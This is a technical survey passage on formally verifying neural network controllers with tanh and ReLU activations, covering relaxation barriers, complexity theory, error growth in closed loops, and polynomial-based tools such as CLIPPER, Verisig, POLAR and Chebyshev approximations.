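In their study of ReLU networks, Salman and colleagues (2019) called this kind of limit the convex relaxation barrier. Chevalier and colleagues summarise the finding as showing that even tight relaxations are sometimes too weak to give a conclusive answer. Splitting gets around the barrier because the union of several convex regions need not be convex. In the example, splitting the input at −1, 0 and 1 reduces the bound on the difference from 0.65 to 0.09.

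The other way around it is to bound several neurons together. A constraint that the two outputs are equal would settle the example immediately. After DeepPoly, Singh and colleagues developed such joint bounds for ReLU networks, and α,β-CROWN adds constraints called cutting planes for a similar purpose. Choosing which neurons to combine is difficult. A layer of 256 neurons, as in the docking controller, has 32,640 pairs and far more groups of three, so a verifier can consider only a small selection.

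### What complexity theory rules out

A verifier can settle any ReLU problem with enough splitting, but it may take a very long time. Deciding whether some allowed input leads to an unsafe output is NP-complete for ReLU networks. A violation is therefore easy to check once found, but no method can be fast on every network unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) proved in *Iterated Narrow Networks* that the problem remains NP-complete even when no layer has more than four ReLU neurons. They also studied networks that feed their output back in as their next input, like a closed loop in discrete time. The problem is NP-complete for a moderate number of steps. It becomes much harder (NEXP-complete) if a short problem statement can specify an exponentially large number of steps. If the number of steps is unlimited, no algorithm can solve the problem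 in every case.

For tanh, exact verification raises a more basic problem. The conditions involve exponentials, and whether an algorithm can decide such conditions at all depends on unproved hypotheses. This sounds like strong support for the claim that tanh makes verification fail, but it only concerns exact answers. Bournez and colleagues also consider robust verification, which allows a small tolerance δ:

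- if some output comes within δ of the unsafe region, the verifier must report it
- if every output stays more than 2δ away, the verifier must answer that there is no violation
- between these two cases, either answer is acceptable.

This version is NP-complete for networks at most six neurons wide, and the theorem covers tanh, the sigmoid and ReLU. By this measure, tanh is no harder than ReLU, provided the specification leaves a small margin. Engineers would normally want a margin anyway, since a controller that is safe only by an unmeasurably small amount is of little use when the plant's equations are approximate.

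These theorems describe the worst possible networks, and trained controllers may be much easier to verify. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, proves that under a standard assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, no exact method can be fast on average for every starting network, even with random noise of about 0.0005 added to every weight, so this hardness doesn't depend on precisely chosen weights. The hard examples have only one hidden layer. Soltanalian doesn't claim that typical trained networks are hard.

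### Open-loop verifiers in 2026

α,β-CROWN, the open-loop verifier that won VNN-COMP 2026, combines nearly all of these techniques. According to Ladner and colleagues, it optimises the bounds of intermediate layers together with the final bound, splits neurons using GenBaB and adds cutting planes. For smaller networks, it can also pass the problem to an exact optimisation solver. It ran on a graphics processor with 24 gigabytes of memory.

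The competition's scoring favours caution. A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, nothing for "unknown", and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The time limits for all the problems in one benchmark add up to at most six hours, an average of 3.6 minutes each if there are 100 problems.

The organisers also had to handle borderline cases like those in the definition of robust verification. In earlier years, a counterexample counted even if it slightly violated the stated conditions, so one tool could prove a property while another "refuted" it, both correctly under the rules. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must satisfy the conditions exactly. If its output misses the unsafe region by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result can't count against another tool's proof.

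A good result in VNN-COMP doesn't carry over directly to controllers. Sasaki and colleagues point out that VNN-COMP tests open-loop specifications, while their own competition tests the behaviour of the whole closed loop. An open-loop problem ends with a yes or no to one question about the network's output, but a closed-loop tool that works step by step needs a new enclosure of the actions at every control step, and each enclosure must stay linked to the states. At 3.6 minutes per step, the pendulum's twenty steps would take 72 minutes.

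The competition's new file format, VNN-LIB 2.0, brings the two kinds of problem somewhat closer. The old format couldn't describe a property that involves applying the same network several times. The new one can describe several networks and nonlinear operations in one problem, which a tool would need to treat a few control steps, including the plant, as a single open-loop question.

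## How errors grow around the control loop

A closed-loop verifier starts each control step from the enclosure it computed in the step before. If that enclosure is loose, the pre-activation intervals at the next step are wider than they need to be. Wider intervals lead to flatter bounding lines around tanh, which make the next enclosure looser. In *Neural Network Verification in Control*, Everett (2021) describes this compounding as a fundamental challenge of feedback loops that contain neural networks. The errors don't always keep growing, and a loop with a single state variable is enough to show when they do.

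### A loop that shrinks every state

Suppose the state is one number x, and each control step replaces it with

x′ = x − 0.5 tanh(x).

The controller is a single tanh neuron whose action moves the state towards zero and never past it. Because the next state x′ increases with the current state x, the interval [−a, a] maps exactly onto an interval with half-width a − 0.5 tanh a. Starting from [−3, 3], the true half-width is 2.50 after one step and 0.025 after ten.

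Interval arithmetic returns a half-width of 3.50 because it combines the state 3 with the action 0.5, which the controller produces only for very negative states.

The DeepZ rule encloses tanh x between the lines λx ± μ, with λ = 1 − tanh² a and μ = tanh a − λa. Substituting them into the loop gives the new half-width

a′ = (1 − 0.5λ)a + 0.5(tanh a − λa) = a + 0.5 tanh a − λa.

For a = 3 this is 3.47, so the enclosure has grown even though every state has moved inwards. DeepPoly gives the same result, because its bounding lines are the same as the zonotope's when the interval spans zero.

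The enclosure shrinks only if 0.5 tanh a is less than λa. The turning point is where

0.5 tanh a = a(1 − tanh² a).

Multiplying both sides by 4cosh² a gives sinh(2a) = 4a, which has the positive solution a ≈ 1.09. The part of the output that still depends on the state, λa, shrinks the enclosure, and the new error, tanh a − λa, widens it. The enclosure therefore shrinks only while the error makes up less than half of the output's half-width. The factor 0.5 in the loop cancels out of this condition, so the threshold is the same for a somewhat stronger or weaker controller.

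| Starting half-width | True half-width after ten steps | Tangent lines | DeepZ rule | Intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.0014 | 0.0014 | 0.039 | 5.78 |
| 1.2 | 0.0019 | 0.0019 | 3.81 | 6.05 |
| 3.0 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 7.94 | 8.00 |

Starting from 1.0, the DeepZ enclosure is 28 times too wide after ten steps, but it keeps shrinking towards zero and would be tight enough to prove most specifications. If the initial set is changed slightly, from 1.0 to 1.2, the enclosure grows forever, eventually by 0.5 per step, and is useless for verification.

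Keeping all the noise symbols from earlier steps wouldn't tighten the bounds here. With only one state variable, each step scales every existing symbol by the same factor, so the total half-width is the same whether the tool keeps the symbols or merges them. Back-substituting through all ten steps with the same lines doesn't help either, because all of the looseness in this loop comes from the choice of lines.

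Tangent lines give the exact half-width at every step because, as with x − tanh x earlier, the worst case lies at an end of the interval. This is special to one dimension. With more variables, the worst case can put a neuron's input in the middle of its interval. For example, suppose x′ = x − 0.5 tanh(x + y), with x and y both between −1.5 and 1.5. The neuron's input ranges over [−3, 3], but the largest next state, 1.5, occurs at x = 1.5 and y = −1.5, where the input is 0. The tangent lines are 0.32 away from the graph there, so they give a bound of 1.66, which is still far better than DeepZ's 1.98.

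Whether the enclosure shrinks also depends on the plant. If the plant damps the state by 20 percent per step, so that x′ = 0.8x − 0.5 tanh x, the DeepZ enclosure shrinks from any starting width. If the plant amplifies the state by 10 percent, the true loop still shrinks every interval with a half-width below about 5, but the DeepZ enclosure shrinks only when the half-width is below 0.88. Plants that amplify deviations, like the inverted pendulum, tend to need controllers most, and they leave the least room for approximation error.

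Splitting the initial set works well in this example. If a verifier cuts [−3, 3] into six pieces of width 1 and follows each with the DeepZ rule, all six enclosures lie within ±0.24 after ten steps, compared with ±7.94 for the whole interval. The pieces widen a little at first, but they reach the steep part of tanh while they are still narrow.

### The wrapping effect

Interval analysis of a loop can lose precision even if every operation in the loop is linear. Suppose each step rotates a two-dimensional state by 45 degrees, and the initial set is a square with sides parallel to the axes. After one step, the true set is the same square tilted by 45 degrees. An analysis that stores only an interval for each variable must enclose it in an axis-parallel box √2 times as wide as the original square. The next step rotates the whole box, including the corners that no real state occupies, and the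 analysis encloses the result in a larger box. After eight steps, the true set is back where it started, but the box is (√2)⁸ = 16 times as wide as the original square and has 256 times its area.

This growth is called the wrapping effect, because it comes from repeatedly wrapping a set in a shape that doesn't fit it. Taking smaller steps makes it worse. A rotation by a small angle φ widens the box by a factor of cos φ + sin φ, or roughly 1 + φ. Over a full turn, the product of these factors approaches e^(2π), about 535, as the steps get smaller.

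A zonotope avoids the problem because rotating it only means rotating its generators. It stays exact through any number of rotations, at least until the tool merges generators to save memory. With a real controller, rotation and nonlinearity occur together, so an analysis that uses boxes between steps accumulates error from both the wrapping effect and its loose linear bounds.

### Where the controller and the plant meet

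One way to verify a closed loop is to connect two existing tools, one that bounds the controller's output and one that computes how the plant moves under any action within those bounds. If the first tool passes on only an interval for each action, the second has no information about which states produce which actions.

The overestimate can be severe even without tanh and with exact action bounds. Let the plant be x′ = x + u and the controller u = −0.5x, so that the true set halves at every step. For x in [−a, a], the actions range over [−0.5a, 0.5a]. The plant analysis adds the two intervals and gets [−1.5a, 1.5a]. After ten steps, the true set is about a thousandth of its original width, while the enclosure is about 58 times the original width, which makes it 3¹⁰, or 59,049, times too wide. A stronger controller, u = −0.8x, makes the true set shrink faster but the enclosure grow faster.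 The analysis would give a tighter bound with no control at all (u = 0), because the enclosure would then keep its original width.

Everett tests this on a double integrator, a linear plant whose state is a position and a velocity. The controller is a ReLU network with two hidden layers of five neurons each. The error in the table is the area of the enclosure divided by the area of the smallest box around simulated states, minus 1.

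| Method | How it treats controller and plant | Error | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CL-CROWN | separately | 654,556 | 0.023 |
| CL-SG-IBP | separately | 70,218 | 0.89 |
| Reach-LP | together | 1,590 | 0.017 |
| Reach-SDP | together | 207 | 43 |
| Reach-LP, 16 pieces | together | 34 | 0.26 |
| Reach-SDP, 16 pieces | together | 12 | 670 |

CL-CROWN and Reach-LP both bound the controller with CROWN. CL-CROWN reduces those bounds to a range of actions, whereas Reach-LP substitutes the linear bounds into the plant's equations, so the action remains a function of the state. This reduces the error about 400-fold and takes no extra time. Reach-SDP uses a slower type of optimisation, and Reach-LP achieves a smaller error than Reach-SDP after cutting the initial set into 16 pieces. Tanh did not cause the huge errors at the top of the table, since the controller uses ReLU and the plant is linear.

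Even so, an error of 1,590 is far too large for most purposes. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* points out that Reach-LP still breaks the dependencies between one time step and the next. The simplest procedure in Li and colleagues' tutorial has the same weakness. It bounds the combined controller and plant over a box of states, uses the resulting box as the next input, and repeats.

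### Carrying the link from step to step

Converting sets more precisely between separate tools can preserve more information. Christian Schilling and colleagues did this in the reachability software JuliaReach, which uses Taylor models for the plant and zonotopes for the controller. A Taylor model is a polynomial plus an interval that bounds the polynomial's error. Before each run of the controller, JuliaReach converts the Taylor model into a zonotope with two generators per dimension. This preserves the linear relationships between the state variables, which a box would lose, and lets each tool use the representation that suits it. However, *Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* notes that such an interface still loses the information about how the controller's outputs depend on its inputs.

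The symbolic zonotopes in that paper avoid the handover altogether. They are affine forms in which every noise symbol has a permanent number, and the controller and the plant use the same numbering throughout. The paper gives a small example with the system x′ = sin x − u + 0.1w, where w is a disturbance between −1 and 1 and x starts in [0, 1]. With x = 0.5 + 0.5s₁, the analysis obtains

u = 0.1 + 0.2s₁ − 0.1s₂

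sin x = 0.45 + 0.42s₁ + 0.03s₄

x′ = 0.35 + 0.22s₁ + 0.1s₂ + 0.03s₄ + 0.1s₅.

The symbol s₁ appears in both the action and the plant, so most of the action's effect cancels against the growth of sin x. The next state has a half-width of 0.45, compared with 0.85 if the controller passed on only the range of u.

Permanent symbols also help between two control updates. To follow the plant accurately, a tool may take many short steps while the action stays fixed. Suppose two such steps are x₁ = −x₀ + u and x₂ = −x₁ + u, with x₀ and u both in [−1, 1]. The u terms cancel, so x₂ = x₀. An analysis that keeps the same symbol for u in both steps therefore returns [−1, 1], while one that treats u as a fresh unknown at each step returns [−3, 3].

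On a laptop, the method took 1.5 seconds to follow the TORA benchmark, a cart with a rotating actuator, through 20,000 short steps. It kept at most 200 symbols at a time. Without splitting the initial set, it verified nearly all the properties that held in the paper's discrete-time benchmarks. The exception was a double pendulum with a larger initial set, where the errors kept accumulating.

For that case, the permanent symbols help to decide where to split. The final enclosure has the form

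c + Rs + Ge,

where s contains the symbols of the initial set and e contains the symbols that cover approximation errors. The size of the e part shows how much of the width is due to the analysis. The s part shows which initial variable has the most influence, and the algorithm cuts the set along that one. After 19 cuts, which took about five seconds in total, the double pendulum's specification was proved for all 20 pieces. Most of the controllers in these tests use ReLU, so the results show the value of keeping dependencies but say little about the paper's tanh rule, which is the same as DeepZ's.

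*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* joins CROWN to Taylor models in a similar spirit. Its tool, DiffReach, represents the state mainly as a linear Taylor model,

c + Az + I,

where z contains the shared unknowns and I is an interval for the remaining error. Such an expression amounts to a lower and an upper linear bound with the same slope. DiffReach therefore makes CROWN use parallel bounds for the controller, so that the action is again a linear Taylor model in the same unknowns and can go straight into the plant's equations. According to the paper, the earlier tools POLAR and CROWN-Reach combine the same ingredients but convert to intervals in between.

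Requiring parallel bounds can loosen the bounds on tanh when the interval is not centred at zero. On an interval centred at zero, the best tangent lines are already parallel, so the requirement has no effect.

On a quadrotor model with continuous-time dynamics, the bounds from immrax, which rely on interval propagation, overflowed to infinity in up to 95 percent of runs and remained very loose after the researchers divided each initial set into 64 pieces. DiffReach took about as long and returned much tighter sets. In a separate test of refinements, dividing the initial set into eight pieces reduced the enclosure's volume from 92 to 28 and increased the running time from 2 to 5 milliseconds.

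Over long periods, DiffReach's errors compound as they do in other tools. When the researchers followed a quadrotor with a neural controller for five times as long as in their main tests, 42 percent of trajectories ended with an infinite enclosure. Splitting the initial set along its three orientation angles reduced this to 24 percent. Among trajectories with finite enclosures, the median volume fell from 18.6 to 6.2 times that of a densely sampled set.

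### Analysing several steps as one

A verifier can also analyse several steps together instead of enclosing the state after each one. It chains copies of the controller and the plant into one long computation and bounds the final state directly in terms of the initial state. In the rotation example, analysing two steps together turns two 45-degree rotations into one 90-degree rotation, and the box around the result doesn't grow. Researchers call this symbolic reachability, and they call the step-by-step version with boxes concrete reachability.

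In DiffReach's experiments with a randomly initialised network as the plant model, bounding ten steps jointly with CROWN gave slightly tighter sets than DiffReach's step-by-step method but took about 100 times as long. Joint analysis may add little if the step-by-step method already preserves the linear dependencies. It improves more on a method that encloses the states in a box at each step.

However, joint analysis can't improve the lines used to enclose tanh. To compute those lines at the fifth step, the verifier needs a pre-activation interval, which usually comes from an earlier pass with boxes. If those boxes are too wide, the lines are nearly flat, and the joint analysis has to use them. This is why the one-variable loop still has a half-width of 7.94 when DeepZ's lines are substituted through all ten steps.

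The long computation also takes a lot of computing power, so it helps to shorten it. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm, FaBRIC, that does this. It computes enclosures forwards from the initial set for most of the time steps and sets of earlier states backwards from the goal or the unsafe region for the rest, so that the two calculations meet at an intermediate step.

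Whether a backward set may be too large or too small depends on the specification. If the system must avoid an unsafe region, the backward set must contain every state that might lead there, and the forward enclosure must not touch it. When the specification is to reach a goal, the set may contain only states that are certain to arrive, and the forward enclosure must lie entirely inside it. Sets for reaching a goal are harder to find. FaBRIC proposes a candidate, often by sampling, and then runs a forward analysis to confirm that all its states reach the goal.

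Whether FaBRIC saves time depends on the system. For a simple car model called Unicycle, it replaced the last 3 of 50 forward steps with backward ones. With the largest controller, FaBRIC took 385 seconds for the reach property and 409 for the avoid property, or 794 in total, while a single forward run covered both in 2,928 seconds. On TORA, a much easier problem, FaBRIC took about 17 seconds to check both properties of the smallest controller, compared with 2 for forward analysis. On a benchmark that involves controlling the orientation of a rigid body, FaBRIC was faster for the avoid property but took up to twice as long for both properties together.

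FaBRIC can't handle tanh controllers in its present form. It encodes each ReLU as a choice between two linear pieces and passes the whole problem to an optimisation solver, but tanh has no exact encoding of that kind.

### Splitting in the middle of a trajectory

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) removes the restriction to ReLU by combining joint analysis with branch and bound. Its verifier, CLIPPER, represents all the time steps as one computation and bounds it with CROWN's backward substitution. It also encloses the plant's nonlinear functions between linear bounds. By default, CLIPPER computes one box per step, and it uses the tighter joint analysis only at steps where the specification check fails.

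If the bounds are still inconclusive, CLIPPER can split a neuron's pre-activation interval or the range of a state variable at any time step, not just the first. For example, a split at step 15 narrows the input of the controller and the plant at that step, and CLIPPER recomputes the later boxes separately for each half. With a limit of 96 pieces, splitting at intermediate steps took 15 to 25 percent longer than splitting only the initial set, but gave final sets 1.4 times smaller on Unicycle and 1.7 times smaller on the orientation benchmark.

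The main experiment uses discrete-time versions of twelve problems from the 2025 closed-loop competition. Sampling showed that four of the specifications fail in these versions, including the one for a TORA controller with a tanh output. Of the other eight, CLIPPER proved six and CORA proved five. CLIPPER took 3.5 seconds to prove the specification for the orientation benchmark, whose controller has 192 sigmoid neurons, so a smooth S-shaped activation function does not by itself prevent a proof.

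CORA was faster than CLIPPER on Unicycle, taking 13 seconds rather than 79, and on both versions of the navigation problem. Akinwande and colleagues suspect that the wrapping effect explains the difference. The reachable set in these problems rotates as the vehicle turns. CORA's zonotopes can rotate with it, but CLIPPER reports its sets as boxes.

In all twelve problems, CLIPPER's selection rule always split a state variable rather than a neuron. According to the paper, this is because most of the error that affects the final bounds comes from approximating the plant. On Unicycle, only 7 of the controller's 500 ReLU neurons had an input interval that spanned zero during the first pass, so the analysis handled the other 493 exactly. These results are good evidence that the activation function is not always the main source of error, but most of that evidence comes from ReLU controllers, whose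 neurons can sometimes be handled exactly, unlike tanh neurons.

The docking problem, with its 512 tanh neurons, doesn't fit that explanation. Its plant equations are linear and need no approximation, yet neither CLIPPER nor the five other tools in the comparison could prove the specification. The initial set is large, with each position coordinate ranging from 70 to 106, and the speed limit in the specification varies with the distance to the other spacecraft. These features probably make the problem harder, but the curvature of tanh is the only nonlinearity inside the loop.

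## Curved bounds: Taylor models, polynomial zonotopes and Chebyshev polynomials

Tanh is curved, so a parabola or a cubic can follow it more closely than a straight line can. A verifier can therefore replace each tanh neuron with one of these curves plus a smaller error than a line would need.

In the one-neuron pendulum controller T = −tanh(θ + ω), the neuron's input is 1.1875 + 0.0875ε₁ + 0.1ε₂. DeepZ's lines have an error radius of 0.017 on this interval, and the best parallel lines have 0.005. Now let d be the input's distance from the middle of its interval, 0.0875ε₁ + 0.1ε₂. The parabola with the same value, slope and curvature as tanh at the middle is

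0.830 + 0.311d − 0.258d²,

and it stays within about 0.0007 of tanh over the whole interval.

### Taylor models and polynomial zonotopes

To benefit from the curve, later steps have to keep its quadratic terms. A Taylor model can do so, since its polynomial part may contain products of noise symbols. Substituting d into the parabola gives the torque as

T = −0.830 − 0.027ε₁ − 0.031ε₂ + 0.0020ε₁² + 0.0045ε₁ε₂ + 0.0026ε₂² + [−0.0007, 0.0007].

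Using a quadratic approximation for sin θ as well gives an enclosure of the next angular velocity that is only 0.3 percent wider than the true range. The excess was 16 percent with DeepZ's lines for tanh and a plain interval for gravity, and it would be about 2 percent with good straight lines for both. Curves improve little on good straight lines here because the interval is short.

A polynomial zonotope also contains a polynomial in shared symbols, but it covers the errors with an ordinary zonotope instead of a box. A small example is

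x = ε₁

y = ε₁² + 0.1β₁,

which describes a thin band along a parabola. The band contains the points (−1, 1) and (1, 1) but not (0, 1), which lies halfway between them, so the set isn't convex. No ordinary zonotope can have this shape. The symbol ε₁ may appear in many terms, while β₁ appears in only one and usually stands for an approximation error.

### Fitting a quadratic to a tanh neuron

Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022), in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, carry such sets through a network layer by layer. Affine layers are exact, as they are for ordinary zonotopes. At each tanh neuron, the method takes four steps:

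1. Compute the pre-activation interval [l, u].
2. Fit a quadratic g(x) = a₁x² + a₂x + a₃ to ten evenly spaced points on the graph of tanh, by least squares.
3. Bound the difference tanh x − g(x) over the whole interval.
4. Substitute the neuron's input into g, and add the error as a new independent symbol.

On [0, 3], for example, the fit is g(x) = −0.182x² + 0.844x + 0.052. Fitting g at ten points doesn't bound its difference from tanh between those points, so the third step must do that. The slope of tanh is always between 0 and 1, and the slope of g on this interval is between −0.251 and 0.844, so their difference changes by at most 1.251 per unit of x. If the verifier samples the difference every 0.0008, the difference changes by at most 0.001 between samples. Adding 0.001 to the largest sampled value and subtracting 0.001 from the smallest therefore gives guaranteed bounds on the difference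 over the whole interval.

This takes about 3,750 evaluations of a short formula and shows that the difference lies between −0.053 and 0.055. The error radius is therefore 0.054, about a quarter of the 0.22 for the best parallel lines on [0, 3].

On an interval centred at zero, a quadratic fits tanh no better than a straight line. Tanh is odd (tanh(−x) = −tanh x), so the fit's x² coefficient is zero and g is itself a straight line. On [−3, 3], this line has an error radius of 0.34, slightly worse than the tangent lines' 0.32. Straight bounds are loosest on wide intervals around zero like this one, and improving on them takes at least a cubic. The best cubic on [−3, 3] has an error of 0.11. Kochdumper and colleagues describe the extension to higher degrees as straightforward, but present the method with quadratics for simplicity.

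In a closed loop, the computed actions depend on the same symbols as the state, and the method preserves this dependence when it passes both to the plant analysis. The plant analysis also uses polynomial zonotopes, so the method avoids a conversion like JuliaReach's, which loses some of the dependencies.

### Choosing the order automatically

Higher-order polynomials fit better but produce many more terms, so it makes sense to use them only where the tighter fit matters. In *Automatic Abstraction Refinement in Neural Network Verification using Sensitivity Analysis*, Ladner and Althoff (2023) start with a straight line for every neuron and raise the order only if the proof fails.

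To decide where to raise the order, the method scores each neuron by multiplying its approximation error by its sensitivity, which measures how strongly a small change at that neuron affects the network's outputs. It then raises the order by one throughout the layer with the highest combined score, recomputes the output set and checks the specification again. Refining a whole layer produces no more terms than refining one of its neurons to the same order, because the number of terms depends on the highest order in the layer.

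Ladner and Althoff compared six scoring rules on random sigmoid networks. In networks with eight or more layers, counting affine and activation layers separately, the rule that multiplies error by sensitivity gave the tightest result on at least eight out of ten networks. For deep networks, the method was up to a thousand times faster than refining every neuron at once.

On a closed-loop quadrotor benchmark, using straight lines in every activation layer made the enclosure grow too large after a few time steps, and the method returned "unknown" after 15 seconds. Raising the polynomial order in the first activation layer was enough for a proof, which took 296 seconds. The earlier tool POLAR took 1,533 seconds.

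### Verisig, Verisig 2.0 and POLAR

Proofs about tanh controllers in closed loops go back to at least 2018. Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018), in *Verisig*, used the identity tanh′ = 1 − tanh² to turn a network into differential equations, which existing tools could already analyse. For a neuron with input z, let g(t) = tanh(tz). This function starts at 0, reaches tanh z at t = 1, and in between satisfies

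dg/dt = z(1 − g²).

Evaluating the neuron therefore means solving this equation over one unit of artificial time, during which the plant's time does not advance. Verisig runs all the neurons in a layer together. It then computes the next layer's inputs from their final values, sets the neurons back to 0 and starts again.

Verisig converts a neural network into a hybrid automaton, a system that alternates between continuous motion and sudden jumps. For a network with N neurons per layer, the automaton has one mode per layer and about 2N continuous variables, one for each neuron's value and one for its input. The conversion is exact, so all the approximation happens in Flow*, a tool that encloses the motion with Taylor models. The approach suits tanh, but *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* notes that it doesn't apply to ReLU.

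In the first experiment, an underpowered car had to back up one hill to gain enough speed to climb another. The controller had 32 sigmoid neurons and a tanh output. Ivanov and colleagues cut the range of starting positions into 13 pieces and proved the required performance for 12 of them, in about three hours altogether. The last piece did contain a failure, as a simulation from its far end scored 88, below the required 90.

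In the second experiment, a quadrotor whose controller had 40 tanh neurons had to stay within 0.32 metres of a planned path for 30 control steps. Verisig proved this for all 16 pieces of the initial set in about seven and a half hours. Ivanov and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the controller's choice among eight discrete actions, which forced Verisig to follow every possible sequence of actions.

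Solving a differential equation for each neuron is slow. *Verisig 2.0* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues) instead approximates each neuron with a Taylor polynomial and an error interval. It uses two techniques to keep these intervals from growing. Shrink wrapping enlarges the polynomial part of a set until it covers the error interval, then resets the interval to zero. Preconditioning describes the set in coordinates that fit it better, so that boxes around errors contain less empty space.

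POLAR approximates activation functions with Bernstein polynomials, which are weighted averages of a function's values at evenly spaced points. It substitutes the Taylor model of a neuron's input into such a polynomial and moves the terms above a chosen degree into the error interval. This gives a Taylor model of the neuron's output in the same variables, so the controller's actions enter the plant's equations as Taylor models. A later version, *POLAR-Express* (2023), was the fastest and gave the tightest bounds of the seven tools in its own comparison.

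Kochdumper and colleagues compared their method with the published times of these tools. The table gives the times for tanh controllers, in seconds.

| Benchmark | State variables | Hidden layers | Verisig | Verisig 2.0 | POLAR | Polynomial zonotopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 2 | 2 × 20 | failed | 48 | 25 | 8 |
| B2 | 2 | 2 × 20 | failed | failed | 3 | failed |
| B3 | 2 | 2 × 20 | 98 | 43 | 38 | 3 |
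| B4 | 3 | 2 × 20 | 23 | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| B5 | 3 | 3 × 100 | failed | 168 | 31 | 2 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 3 × 20 | failed | 1,512 | 312 | 2 |

The times come from different computers, so small differences mean little. At least one tool proved every specification in the table, which is strong evidence that tanh by itself doesn't prevent closed-loop proofs. The benchmark problems are small, though. The largest network has 300 hidden neurons, fewer than the docking controller that no tool in CLIPPER's comparison could verify.

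Kochdumper and colleagues attribute their method's speed partly to how it stores errors, since the error intervals of Taylor models grew rapidly in Verisig 2.0 and POLAR. They also found that fitting a curve across the whole interval usually works better for tanh than a Taylor expansion.

### Why Taylor expansions fail on wide intervals

A Taylor polynomial matches a function's value and derivatives at a single point. Whether adding terms makes it more accurate over a whole interval depends on how the function behaves at complex numbers. Since tanh z = sinh z / cosh z, tanh becomes infinite wherever cosh z is zero. On the imaginary axis cosh(iy) = cos y, which is zero at y = ±π/2, so tanh has poles at ±iπ/2 even though it is smooth on the real line.

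A Taylor series converges only within the largest disc around its centre that contains no pole. For tanh at 0, the radius of this disc is π/2, or about 1.57. At another centre m it is √(m² + π²/4), which for the pendulum example is 1.97. The interval there had a half-width of only 0.19, so the parabola worked well. On [−3, 3], a Taylor expansion is useless:

| Highest power | Taylor error on [−1, 1] | Smallest possible error on [−1, 1] | Taylor error on [−3, 3] | Smallest possible error on [−3, 3] |
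|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.055 | 2.0 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.095 | 0.005 | 7.0 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.038 | 0.0004 | 25 | 0.04 |

On the wide interval, each additional Taylor term makes the error larger, even though tanh never leaves the range from −1 to 1.

Chebyshev interpolation comes close to the smallest possible error. It matches the function at points spread across the whole interval, more densely near the ends, and it converges as long as no pole lies on the interval itself. For an interval of half-width w with the nearest pole at distance d directly above its midpoint, each extra degree divides the error by roughly

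ρ = d/w + √(1 + d²/w²).

For tanh on [−3, 3], ρ is 1.65, so raising the degree by two divides the error by about 2.7. This matches the last column of the table.

Xie and Alanwar prove what this means for a verifier that accepts an error of at most tol. For high degrees N, a Taylor polynomial can meet this limit only on intervals whose half-width is at most about

d · tol^(1/N).

For small tolerances this stays below d, the distance to the pole, however high the degree N is. This cap is smallest when the interval is centred at zero, where tanh changes sign. Chebyshev polynomials have no such cap, and the degree they need grows roughly in proportion to the interval's width.

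Xie and Alanwar describe nearly all current tools as based on Taylor expansions. But the theorem doesn't apply to the least-squares fits of Kochdumper and colleagues or to POLAR's Bernstein polynomials, because neither expands tanh around a single point. Bernstein polynomials converge slowly, though. For the sigmoid on [−4, 4] at degree 8, the error is 2.1 for Taylor, 0.059 for Bernstein and 0.0018 for Chebyshev.

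### What Chebyshev polynomials change in a closed loop

Xie and Alanwar ran the same polynomial-zonotope analysis twice, changing only whether it approximated functions such as tanh with Taylor or Chebyshev polynomials. At degree 4, switching from Taylor to Chebyshev moved two specifications from "unknown" to "proved". They covered an oscillator with a damping term containing 1/(1 + x²) and an oscillator whose damping switches through a steep sigmoid. Both states had to stay within ±3.2 for 100 steps and end within ±0.5. The Taylor enclosures diverged at steps 17 and 21, while the Chebyshev enclosures stayed bounded for all 100 steps.

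These results have limited relevance to tanh controllers. Neither system contains a neural network, and Xie and Alanwar deliberately chose initial sets that were too large for the Taylor version but not for the Chebyshev version.

They also tested neural controllers, including tanh networks for the TORA benchmark and for adaptive cruise control. With the published initial sets, both versions proved the specifications, and their enclosures agreed to eight digits. The versions differed only when the researchers enlarged the initial sets. For TORA, the Chebyshev version could handle a set 1.67 times as wide as the other version could, and for cruise control 1.05 times as wide. The largest sets that each version could handle for TORA were more than a hundred times as wide as the published one. But both versions could prove the published safety limits only for initial sets up to the same size,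 because at that size the true states already come close to those limits.

Experiments on single layers show why Chebyshev enclosures improve so little on Taylor ones when the sets are narrow. For random tanh layers with a pre-activation half-width of 0.5, the Taylor enclosure was only 1.02 times as wide as the Chebyshev one. The ratio rose to 3.1 at a half-width of 2 and to 46 at a half-width of 6. After two to four layers, it settled at about 1.3.

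In a closed loop, the gain also shrinks because the analysis puts its remaining errors in a box at every step, so the wrapping effect limits both versions. Splitting can make up much of the difference. In one test on the first oscillator, just below the Chebyshev version's limit, the Taylor version needed two pieces instead of one and took twice as long.

The advantage over the Taylor baseline also depends on how tight the baseline's error bounds are. In the first round of experiments, these bounds were 9 to 30 times larger than the true errors on sigmoid-like functions. After Xie and Alanwar tightened them, the advantage in closed loops fell from 33–38 percent to 9–22 percent.

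For some systems, a change of polynomial can't help much or at all:

- If the plant's equations are polynomials, the analysis has nothing to approximate, and the two versions return identical sets.
- Sine, cosine and the exponential function have no poles, so the width that a verifier can handle at a given degree at most doubles.
- ReLU has its kink on the real line itself. Chebyshev polynomials gave no improvement for a ReLU controller and did slightly worse on isolated ReLU layers.

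All of these proofs concern a discrete-time model, which replaces the plant's differential equation with a standard numerical integration step. They don't cover the integration error or the states between samples. Xie and Alanwar point out that existing methods can bound both, and that the extra work would be the same for either kind of polynomial. Without those bounds, the proofs guarantee less than those from a tool that encloses the continuous motion.

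### The price of curved sets

Applying a polynomial of order o to an expression with h terms can produce on the order of h^o terms. A layer of 256 tanh neurons, as in the docking controller, adds 256 error symbols, and squaring an expression that contains all of them gives 32,896 products. Each quadratic layer also doubles the degree.

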